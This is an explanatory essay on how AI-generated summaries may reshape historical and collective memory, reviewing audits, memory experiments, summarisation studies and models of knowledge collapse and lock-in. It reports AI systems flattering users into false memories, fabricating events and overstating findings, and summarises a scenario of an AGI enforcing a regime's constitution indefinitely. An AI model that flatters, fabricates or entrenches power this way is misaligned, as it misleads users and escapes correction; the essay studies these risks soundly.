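In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) covered far more events with newer models. They compiled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a distorted one that a government or movement had promoted. Five mid-sized models wrote about every event in 11 formats, such as a news article, a book chapter and a museum label. Three other models then judged whether each text was closer to the factual account.

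With neutral instructions, between 11% and 32% of texts departed from the factual account, depending on the model. The main failure was omission: texts mentioned an event but softened or left out its worst facts. Some texts replaced the event altogether. Asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a dam failure that never happened instead of the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym. When the instructions requested the distorted version, 81% to 97% of texts departed from the factual account. Ortu and colleagues wrote the reference accounts without historians, and the three judges gave noticeably different rates, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

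The models in the Vienna exhibition about Moritz Schlick's murder also differed in whom they left out. Jahrmann and colleagues compared 115 introductions to the game by nine models. Schlick's name appeared in all of Claude's introductions and none of Gemini's. Leaving him out was not necessarily a mistake, because the models had instructions to bring in the murder later in the game. Only four models ever named Kurt Schuschnigg, the Austrian chancellor at the time. Llama 3.1 reported that the German president Hindenburg's health was improving, two years after his death. Each model's texts tended to resemble one another more than those of other models, and their tone ranged from clearly negative to very positive.

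The models also explained the murder differently. In the game, ChatGPT emphasised the influence of right-wing ideology on the killer, Johann Nelböck. When the team asked Grok and Mistral to check the transcript, both put more weight on Nelböck's personal grievances and mental health. Historians still debate why he did it, so a user who consulted only one of these models could mistake its explanation for settled fact.

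Asking another model or asking in another language can therefore restore some of the missing variety. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that a model may credit an invention to different people depending on the language of the question. A class in Lisbon that asks in Portuguese about the first aeroplane may hear of the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, while a class that asks in English may not. Neither class has a reason to ask again in the other language unless the model mentions that the credit is disputed. The size of this effect varied widely between models, which suggests that developers could change it, for example by having models mention such disputes.

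## From generated text to what people remember

Similar accounts of the past can change collective memory only if people remember them. Psychologists were studying how one person's retelling changes another's memory long before language models existed. Their experiments suggest what could happen when many people read similar summaries.

### What a retelling leaves out

Recalling one detail of an event can make related details harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. *Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Hirst and Koppel, 2007) showed that this effect spreads from speaker to listener. Pairs of people studied the same material, then one person in each pair recalled part of it while the other listened, and both took a memory test. The material was word pairs in one experiment and stories in another, and in the last experiment the participants simply talked to each other. Each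 time, both speakers and listeners forgot related details that the speaker had left out.

Geana, Duker and Coman (2019), in *An experimental study of the formation of collective memories in social networks*, illustrate such tests with a story that includes a trip to Coney Island, with ice cream and a walk on the beach, and a school day, with lunch and a test. If a speaker mentions only the ice cream, listeners will tend to remember the ice cream better than the school lunch, but the beach worse than the school lunch. The speaker mentioned neither the beach nor the lunch, so silence alone cannot explain the difference. Listeners remember the beach less well because it belongs to the same episode as the ice cream.

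The usual explanation is that listeners silently recall the story along with the speaker. Someone reading a summary might do the same, but only if they already know the story. A resident of Orrin Falls, the invented town, might know that settlers founded it in 1868 and that the mill families stayed away from the meeting. Reading a summary that gives only the date could make the mill families harder for that resident to recall. A newcomer who reads the same summary never learns about them. Most readers are newcomers to most historical subjects, so the facts that readers never learn from a summary probably matter more than the ones it makes them forget.

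The effect also has limits. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation*, a 2009 study of people's own memories of the September 11 attacks, found it in response times, so the details had become slower to recall but were not necessarily lost. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, found it only for items that come readily to mind as examples of their category. The effect can even reverse. Abel and Baeuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, found that hearing part of the material could help listeners recall the rest when they had lost mental access to the setting in which they learned it. The summary might therefore help an elderly resident who has not thought about the mill families for years to remember them.

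### From pairs to groups

Coman, Momennejad and colleagues (2016), in *Mnemonic convergence in social networks*, tested whether such changes add up across a group. They put 140 people into fourteen groups of ten. As Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016) describes, everyone read about four fictional Peace Corps volunteers and typed out what they remembered. Each person then chatted online with three others in the group, for two and a half minutes each, and typed out their memories again.

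To compare two people's memories, researchers in this field calculate

similarity = (details both remembered + details both forgotten) ÷ all details studied

and average it over every pair in the group. The average rose after the chats. It rose more in groups whose conversations were widely spread than in groups where people mostly talked within a small subgroup, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology*.

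Later experiments complicated that last result. In nine groups of 16, Geana and colleagues found that similarity rose by 0.089 when the groups had tight subgroups and by 0.040 when they did not. In their design, the people who linked subgroups talked first and then carried what they had heard back to their own. *Bridge ties bind collective memories* tested the effect of order directly and found that similarity rose by 0.22 when the linking conversations came first and by 0.18 when they came later, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. People in the groups of 16 recalled 66% of the details before the conversations and 69% afterwards, so their memories did not become poorer as they became more alike.

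One person's influence on what others remember fades quickly along a chain of conversations. Geana and colleagues cite earlier work in which both the strengthening and the forgetting of memories reached only three steps from the source. Enz and Coman (2020), in *Propagation of Health Information in Networked Communities*, found that the people who started such chains had minimal influence on what the group finally remembered. A public figure's influence may reach further. Coman, Kolling and colleagues (2012), in *Mnemonic convergence*, found that a public figure's effect on someone's memories spreads through later conversations between people with similar attitudes.

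Like a textbook or a national broadcaster, a chatbot reaches each person directly, so its influence doesn't have to survive a chain of retellings. A small calculation shows that the experiments' predictions for millions of readers depend on whether those readers get summaries that leave out the same details.

Suppose each person remembers each detail of an event with a probability of 0.66, independently of everyone else. Two people match on a detail if both remember it or both forget it, so their expected similarity is 0.66² + 0.34², or 0.55. Now everyone reads a summary containing the same half of the details. Let recall rise to 0.9 for those details and fall to 0.3 for the rest:

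- Details in the summary: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- Details left out: 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58

Average similarity is now 0.70, although average recall has only fallen from 0.66 to 0.60. If each person instead reads about a different, randomly chosen half, every detail has a 0.6 chance of being remembered, and similarity is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, slightly lower than before anyone read anything.

The figures of 0.9 and 0.3 are invented and probably exaggerate the forgetting. But the calculation shows why shared omissions matter so much, and Ortu and colleagues found that omission was the main fault in models' accounts of contested events. The experiments used short, mostly fictional stories, and Coman's groups finished in 30 to 40 minutes. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a review from November 2026, argues that repeated retelling could make neglected parts of a community's past fade,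 but cautions against reading too much into laboratory effects. Nobody seems to have repeated the group experiments with a language model as the speaker.

### False memories after talking with a chatbot

Experiments with language models have mostly tested individuals, and have looked at false details more than missing ones. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. A quarter were not questioned. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, from a written survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot running on a language model. One misleading question was about a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had come on foot.

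The language model had instructions to agree with every answer and elaborate on it. If someone confirmed that there was a camera, the chatbot praised their attention and added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people later accepted.

| Questioning | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
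| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Errors did not differ significantly between the scripted chatbot and the survey, so the model's extra errors seem to come from its flattering feedback and not from chatting itself. Chan and colleagues did not test a human interviewer giving the same feedback, who might have done just as much harm. The gap in errors between the model group and the unquestioned group also shrank in a week, from 26 points to 16, because people in the unquestioned group made more mistakes as time passed. Those who had talked to the model were still more confident in their false memories than the unquestioned group.

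A follow-up study came closer to how people learn about public events. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read a summary by GPT-4o, others discussed the article with it, and a control group did neither. For half of each AI group, the model mixed false points with true ones. Everyone then judged whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had been in the article.

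People who had talked with the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. The result for misleading summaries is less clear. The published abstract reports an increase in false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the increase as too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. This is unfortunate because reading a summary with a few errors is the most common of these situations in daily life.

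Chatbots can also be designed to protect memory. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* reports that witnesses who gave an early account to a chatbot were more accurate and invented fewer details in a later interview than a control group. They did about as well as witnesses who gave theirs to a person. Recalling an event soon afterwards probably helps people remember it, as long as nobody suggests the answers.

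Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, gave 28 people a GPT assistant to help them write statements about a 36-second robbery video. Part of the experiment compared the assistant's default instructions with a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. People's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall better with the protocol, and they judged the intruder more harshly with the default. Everyone had an assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether either version was better than writing alone.

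### What people keep from a summary

Even an accurate summary may leave a weaker impression than its sources. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, comparing people who learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary with people who used web search. When participants then wrote advice for a friend, the chatbot users' advice was less informative. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that the gap remained when both groups had identical facts. Another 1,501 people, who did not know where the advice came from, found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

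The advice people write just after reading shows how they organise the material, but not what they will remember a year later. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* also points out that participants were paid regardless of what they wrote, so they had little reason to make an effort.

*ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch* describes a more direct test of retention. Students studied with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored lower. They had also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8, but PsyPost's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* reports that the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for study time. This adjustment can't fully separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of study time, because ChatGPT itself shortened the work, and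 students who studied for long hours despite having it may differ from the rest.

People also lose track of where their knowledge came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people develop ideas both alone and with a chatbot. A week later, participants often misremembered which ideas and texts they had produced with the chatbot's help. Someone who has forgotten that a date came from a chatbot can't warn the next person to check it.

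### How summaries change what they summarise

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they were based on. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the quantity. "Sixty of the 100 patients slept better" becomes "patients sleep better".
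- It moves the result from the past tense, which refers to the people in the study, into the present.
- It turns a description into advice, such as "doctors should offer the drug".

The most common change was dropping the quantity, and the same could happen to a historian's findings. "In the three towns studied, most mill families had left by 1880" might become "mill families left", and a reader in a fourth town would take it as a fact about their own ancestors.

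Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of additional broad conclusions in each model's 100 summaries, first with a plain request for a summary and then with a request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
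| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made most of these models worse. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, worked better. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would. A broad conclusion is also not necessarily a mistake, and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified each one. The tests ended in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all the models, although the newer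 models tested did worse than the older ones.

News summaries have a wider range of faults. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a test in which the rate of misrepresentation was 15% for ChatGPT, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a larger test in 2025, in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major factual errors, including invented details and outdated information.

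The broadcasters have a stake in the result because assistants compete with them for readers. They also did not grade their own journalists' summaries for comparison. Checking the wrong attributions probably takes as long as checking those that Wiki Education found in student articles.

### How far summaries replace sources

These faults matter less if people go on to read the original. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of their visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The two kinds of search differ, though, because Google tends to show a summary for full questions, which a short answer can often settle. Even without a summary, most visits ended with no click on a result.

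Wikipedia's human traffic has dropped by 8% while visits by AI companies' bots have grown, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026). In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation had announced a fall of about that size compared with the same months of 2024, and attributed it to generative AI and social media. Jimmy Wales called the loss "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Chatbots have not replaced the encyclopedia, but someone who gets Wikipedia's account through a chatbot may see no footnotes and has no edit button for correcting a mistake.

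Chatbots may lead some people to read more widely. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of browsing in natural settings, reports findings consistent with more individual exploration among users of language models and a shift in which sites get attention. It also notes that little is known about how adopting a chatbot changes people's use of the rest of the web. A fall in visits to one site therefore does not show that people see fewer sources overall.

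### Generated lessons and tutoring software

People first encounter much of their society's canon at school. Peters and Chin-Yee cite surveys in which the share of American teenagers who used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% to 26% between 2023 and 2025. Teachers and publishers use models too, but "AI in education" covers two very different uses. Tutoring software may choose which human-written exercise a pupil sees next, whereas in generated lessons the model writes the account that the pupil learns.

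South Korea's AI digital textbooks were mostly tutoring tools. Publishers prepared the material and software adapted it to each pupil. Schools began using them in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computing, and that August the National Assembly reduced them from official textbooks to optional material. The episode provides little evidence about whether a model can write an accurate history lesson, although it is sometimes described as the failure of textbooks written by AI.

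A literature course at the University of California, Los Angeles came closer to that. The course, offered in early 2025, covered the Middle Ages to the seventeenth century, and a platform called Kudu generated its textbook from the lecture notes, slides and videos of the professor, Zrinka Stahuljak. She could compare the result with material she knew well, which a teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson on an unfamiliar war cannot do.

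Outside school, people often see generated history with no teacher to correct it. Makhortykh and colleagues describe social media platforms flooded with such content, including videos of famous events, short histories of particular communities and fake photographs of concentration camp victims. No survey seems to have measured how many pupils learn from generated lessons or videos, or checked a random sample of these materials for errors. The audits of chatbots' answers about history are the nearest substitute, and they tested text that no teacher had corrected.

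Evidence on learning is more plentiful and often favourable. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which associated the use of language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, separates models that act as personal learning aids from models that generate teaching content:

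| Use of the model | Trials | Students | Gain in knowledge, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal learning aid | 12 | 955 | 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.94 |
| Content generator | 3 | 359 | 0.99 | −1.04 to 3.01 |

A gain of 0.53 would lift an average student to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group. But results varied so much between trials that the reviewers would expect a new one to find an effect anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, which means generated content could do serious harm or bring a very large benefit. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The students in these trials were also training to be health workers, and their exam questions usually have agreed answers. In history, a pupil can correctly give the date of a massacre even if the lesson left out who carried it out.

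The gains are consistent with the poorer retention among students who studied with ChatGPT, because a tool that makes students work differs from one that does the work for them. Students do not always notice which kind they are using. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates with ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* discusses a compromise in which students use a model to clarify the question and draft an answer, then confirm the facts through a search engine. That would bring them back to the sources but would use up some of the time saved.

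### The missing long-term study

None of these experiments followed people for longer than a few weeks, and no study appears to have tracked how a population's memory of events changes over years of using models. *The calculator analogy* notes that longitudinal studies of learning with language models do not exist yet. Makhortykh and colleagues say the long-term consequences for individual and collective memory are unclear.

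In such a study, researchers would need to ask people to recall a fixed set of events in their own words before showing them any options. The set should include details that usually appear in generated text and details that are usually left out, since the laboratory work predicts opposite changes in the two. Researchers would also have to record how confident people are in each memory and where they think they learned it. They should measure the similarity between people's recollections separately, because a population can become more accurate and more uniform at the same time.

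Recalling an event strengthens some memories of it and weakens others, so a panel that answers the same questions every year would gradually stop resembling the public. Adding a fresh sample each year would show how large that effect was.

The researchers would have to measure people's use of models from logs, with users' permission, because people misremember what a chatbot contributed. The researchers would also need dated copies of the main chatbots' answers about each event. Without these copies, nobody could tell in 2035 whether a common mistake had started in a model's answer from 2027 or in a television series.

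Chatbot users and non-users differ in age, schooling and curiosity, so comparing them would not be enough to isolate the chatbot's effect on memory. One solution is to encourage a random half of the participants to use a chatbot for questions about history, then compare the halves. This requires a large sample. If encouragement persuades an extra 20% of people to use a chatbot, and using it changes the chance of remembering some detail by 5 percentage points, the two halves will differ by only 1 point. To detect that reliably with one yes-or-no question that about half of people get right, the study would need roughly 39,000 people in each half. Asking each person about many details would reduce the number.

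The baseline is the hardest part to obtain, because hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before anyone measured what they remembered. Older surveys of historical knowledge can partly fill this gap for famous events. For places like Orrin Falls, the only evidence may be recorded interviews with residents, if a local library happened to make them.

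## When a distorted record could become permanent

Several researchers have worked out, mostly in theory, how a false account could become so entrenched that people could hardly correct it, a state they call lock-in. There is no long-term study, so nobody can say how far generated text has changed what people remember.

The survey *what is lock in* includes a broad definition of lock-in, which covers any property of the world that will very probably stay the same for a very long time. By that standard, 1066 is locked in as the year of the Norman Conquest, which does no harm because the date is right. The worry is about accounts that are false or omit something important, and that persist even though people would rather know the truth.

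### Drift and control

An account can become fixed through drift, which nobody intends, or through control, in which an owner or a government decides its content. The wrong founding date of Orrin Falls spread by drift, because the travel company, the reporter and the Wikipedia editor each took a shortcut without meaning to deceive anyone. According to research reviewed by Ortu and colleagues, governments have tried to control history through censorship, revised school lessons, political repression and cultural erasure. A company has similar power over a reference work if it owns both the articles and the log of changes, as Grokipedia's owner does.

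Drift is easier to correct than censorship because nobody defends the error. If someone finds the 1868 minutes, the town council has little reason to hide them. But nobody has much reason to look for them either, whereas a ban often prompts exiles and victims' families to keep copies.

Over centuries, neglecting a text can do as much damage as banning it. Peterson (2024) gives two examples from antiquity in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. Modern readers know the religious teacher Basilides only through the writings of opponents, who sometimes misrepresented him. Aristarchus of Samos held in the third century BCE that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Peterson suggests that astronomers might have reconsidered the idea sooner if earlier scholars had not neglected his works.

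Drift can also make knowledge easier to control. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that if a few models become the main distributors of knowledge, a few institutions, many of them private, will again decide which knowledge spreads.

### Arguments about the very long term

The philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a main concern of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson describes it as a future time after which the values behind people's actions no longer change.

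In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill now finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody could leave, while some of the most worrying cases involve powerful people who could change course but never do. He prefers to speak of effects that could easily have turned out differently and then last for a large part of civilisation's future.

Sceptics reply that history has always been in flux, so the effects of present choices will wash out. MacAskill compares this to watching a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles. Rulers have lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced rebellions, foreign rivals and new technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could remove many of these limits. The essay summarises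 a procedure from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, for preserving a constitution indefinitely:

1. A dominant government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement as a goal.
2. The government gives the AGI power to enforce it, for example through police and military robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's parameters in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
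4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can at first secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Most of these arguments are about values and power and do not depend on the historical record. A government could enforce a constitution for a thousand years, or divide up the galaxy, while keeping an accurate history of how it came to do so. But three also apply to the record. Many identical copies, checked against an original, would protect either a true document or a false official history. A government that controls the archives for ten years can destroy the papers that would discredit it, which makes it easier to keep control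 for the next twenty. MacAskill also suggests that people may one day be able to alter their own minds so that no new evidence could shake a chosen belief. The true record could then survive without changing their beliefs.

A belief can die out while records of it survive, as in one of MacAskill's historical examples. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Historians can still study Catharism, partly because the inquisitors who helped destroy it kept records.

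### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people with added authority, and then learn them again. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually cause a population to drift into agreement on false beliefs, held so confidently that contrary evidence hardly matters.

Their mathematical model has N participants, one AI and N − 1 human users, who all try to estimate an unknown number. The users keep taking imperfect measurements. Each user combines their own measurements with the AI's current estimate, giving more weight to whichever seems more precise. The AI forms its estimate from the users' estimates in the same way. Two weights describe trust. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's stated confidence, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking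 the other's confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

The users' mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already contains their own. Each time a belief travels from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues proved that the group finds the true number if the number of users multiplied by both trust values is 1 or less, and never finds it if the product is greater. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and a belief's weight shrinks to about 1.5% of its original value after 20 round trips. With both values at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the weight grows 45-fold over the same number of trips. New measurements still arrive, but they add weight at a steady rate and cannot keep up with exponential growth. In their simulations with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on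 a false value.

The proof shows that the group will be wrong, but not by how much. The group locks in roughly an average of everyone's early measurements. If 100 users make independent errors, most of these cancel out and the final estimate may be close to the truth. The error will be large only if many users start with the same mistake, for instance because they all read the same page. Qiu and colleagues also accept that people trust each member less as a group grows, so a large group doesn't guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking and abilities that models acquire from sources other than people also make lock-in less likely.

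They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people did not know that the authority had based its view on theirs. In every simulation, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 were opposite positions.

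One model played every part, so some of this agreement may come from the model's own biases. The simulated people also never received new evidence. Qiu and colleagues say later simulations should include it, because a belief is locked in only if people keep it after seeing new evidence.

For evidence from real users they turned to WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models over about a year in 2023 and 2024. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. A program extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main measure of diversity was

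D = 1 − log(average of T ÷ t) ÷ log T

Here T is the size of the whole tree, and t is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. D is 1 if the concepts people mention are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main tests covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

| Test | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did diversity fall over the year? | GPT-4 | Fell (p < 0.05) |
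| Did diversity fall over the year? | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Did the trend turn downwards when the site switched to a new model version? | Both, three switches | Yes, each time (p < 0.05) |
| Did individual users' diversity fall after switches? | Most active 1% | Fell (p = 0.07) |

The second test is the most interesting because most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests the new version caused it. Even so, Qiu and colleagues call the support for their hypothesis partial. Diversity rose among GPT-3.5 users, and the result for one of the three switches became unclear when they used other measures. Something else that changed over time could have caused the bends, and they do not know why a new version would have this effect. They also note that lower diversity is a much weaker condition than lock-in.

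The data also show what people asked about in their messages rather than what they believed. The range of topics could narrow simply because people learned what the chatbot was good for. The analysis does not test whether anyone's beliefs were false or had become harder to change.

### When rare knowledge is not worth looking for

Peterson's model concerns what people choose to learn. It represents all knowledge about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can do their own research, which samples the whole curve, or use a cheaper AI, which samples only the middle, or do nothing. In the default version, the AI covers a little more than half of the curve. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, and people earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. People therefore earn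 more from rare knowledge as it becomes scarcer, which gives them a reason to go back to it.

In the default version this incentive was too weak. Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations the gap was 0.09 if the AI cost as much as research, 0.22 if it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last two gaps as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

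Without generations in Peterson's model, public knowledge lost its tails and then stayed stable. When Peterson included them, it kept narrowing, because each new generation mistook what the previous one knew for everything there was to know and searched only within that range. A "generation" could also be a step in a chain of AI systems, such as a summary of an article that a model wrote from edited Wikipedia pages. People who quickly noticed the value of rare knowledge could offset much of the damage.

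Peterson counts knowledge as lost if everyone thinks it is not worth seeking, even if it is still in an archive. The minutes of Orrin Falls could stay in their box for centuries without affecting what anyone believes.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, a homeowner who looks up a deed at the county archive may come across the founding minutes and tell the local newspaper. If an AI answers the question instead, the homeowner saves a trip, but the newspaper gets no story. Each person decides better in the short run, while shared knowledge shrinks. It can fall to zero if the AI is accurate enough and people cut back their own efforts sharply enough. *Cognitive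 Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that summaries of the model often leave out the condition about effort.

Some trends fit these models. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found people were less active on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But Wright and colleagues found that models' claims became more varied between 2022 and 2025. In Peterson's terms, AI has been covering more of the curve, though still less than a web search does.

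People might also escape the trap by checking what they copy. Le describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which the population did better when people could relearn something for themselves after copying it from an AI had failed. That works for a recipe or a computer program, where a bad copy soon causes trouble, but a town can celebrate its anniversary in the wrong year without anyone noticing that the recorded founding date is wrong.

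### A toy model of bias and evidence

A toy model can help separate two causes of lasting error, bias and the loss of independent evidence. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Let x be the figure that the record gives for something, and θ the figure that independent evidence supports. In each cycle, a share s of the new record comes from earlier output, with an added bias b, and the rest comes from the evidence:

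x′ = s(x + b) + (1 − s)θ

The record stops changing when x′ equals x. Solving for x gives the lasting error:

x − θ = sb ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose the minutes list 100 people at the founding meeting of Orrin Falls, and each retelling adds six.

| Share from earlier output (s) | Lasting error | Attendance in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | b/3 | 102 |
| 0.5 | b | 106 |
| 0.9 | 9b | 154 |
| 0.99 | 99b | 694 |
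| 1 | No limit | Six more every cycle |

Doubling the bias doubles the error, but raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the error eleven times as large. The error is also reversible as long as s is below 1. If the record stands at 154 and historians bring s down to 0.25, the next three cycles give 115, 105 and 103. If s is exactly 1, a single old mistake would stay forever, even with no further bias. Whether a distortion becomes permanent therefore depends more on the loss of independent evidence than on how biased the models are.

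The share of generated text on the web is a poor guide to s, because a model may have polished a page whose facts came from an archive. The reverse also happens. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article based on its answer, unaided. No detector would flag the article. The value of s must also vary greatly by subject, from very low for the Second World War to perhaps very high for a small town.

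Real people weigh sources less mechanically than the formula does. A careful historian would trust the minutes over a hundred travel sites, which amounts to lowering s. Models may be able to learn something similar. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a simulation in which models received three rounds of reports that only repeated earlier claims, some of them through simulated people, and then one piece of fresh evidence. Training the models to give repeated reports less weight cut their average errors by 65% to 77% in one model family and 79% to 91% in another, depending on the measure.

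### What can still correct a false account

Historians have recovered the truth after long and determined falsification. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them at Katyn. German forces announced in 1943 that they had found graves there, and the Soviet government blamed Germany for almost fifty years. It admitted responsibility in 1990, and two years later Russia released the Politburo's original order for the killings. Poles abroad had continued to press the case, using evidence that Soviet censors could not reach.

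Scholars can discredit a false account even when they have no original to compare it with. For centuries popes relied on the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the Roman emperor supposedly gave them power over the western empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery, partly because its Latin contained words from a later period. A historian might similarly doubt a record that dates a town to 1851 after finding an 1860 census that lists a sawmill but no town.

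These cases are encouraging but selective, because people know only about the falsifications that were exposed. They also concern a massacre and the power of the papacy, subjects that many people had reason to keep investigating. Few towns the size of Orrin Falls have a professional historian, let alone several who disagree.

Rival models and archives offer some protection where historians are scarce. *Same question, different history* compares language models to older institutions of memory, such as monuments and textbooks, but finds that a model holds many partial national records instead of one fixed account. Hodel and West compared single models with groups of models, then repeated the comparison using larger models and more data. The single model deteriorated faster in the repeat, so rivals may matter even more for larger models, though the largest model they tested had only about 350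 million parameters.

Competing AI models can help correct one another only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of giving a wrong date. If they learned the date from separate sources, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If they all learned it from the same page in Common Crawl, the chance is still 10%, and their agreement makes the wrong date look better supported. Three chatbots may also run on the same company's model. With few suppliers, a government that wants to control an account of events has fewer companies to pressure.

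AI models cannot replace a lost original, however many there are. If a fire destroyed the 1868 minutes before anyone had scanned them, almost everything written later about the founding of Orrin Falls would derive from earlier accounts. A settler's letter or an old newspaper might still turn up and establish the date. If an event was recorded only on web pages, there may be nothing to find unless someone saved the pages before they disappeared.

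## Marking where a text came from

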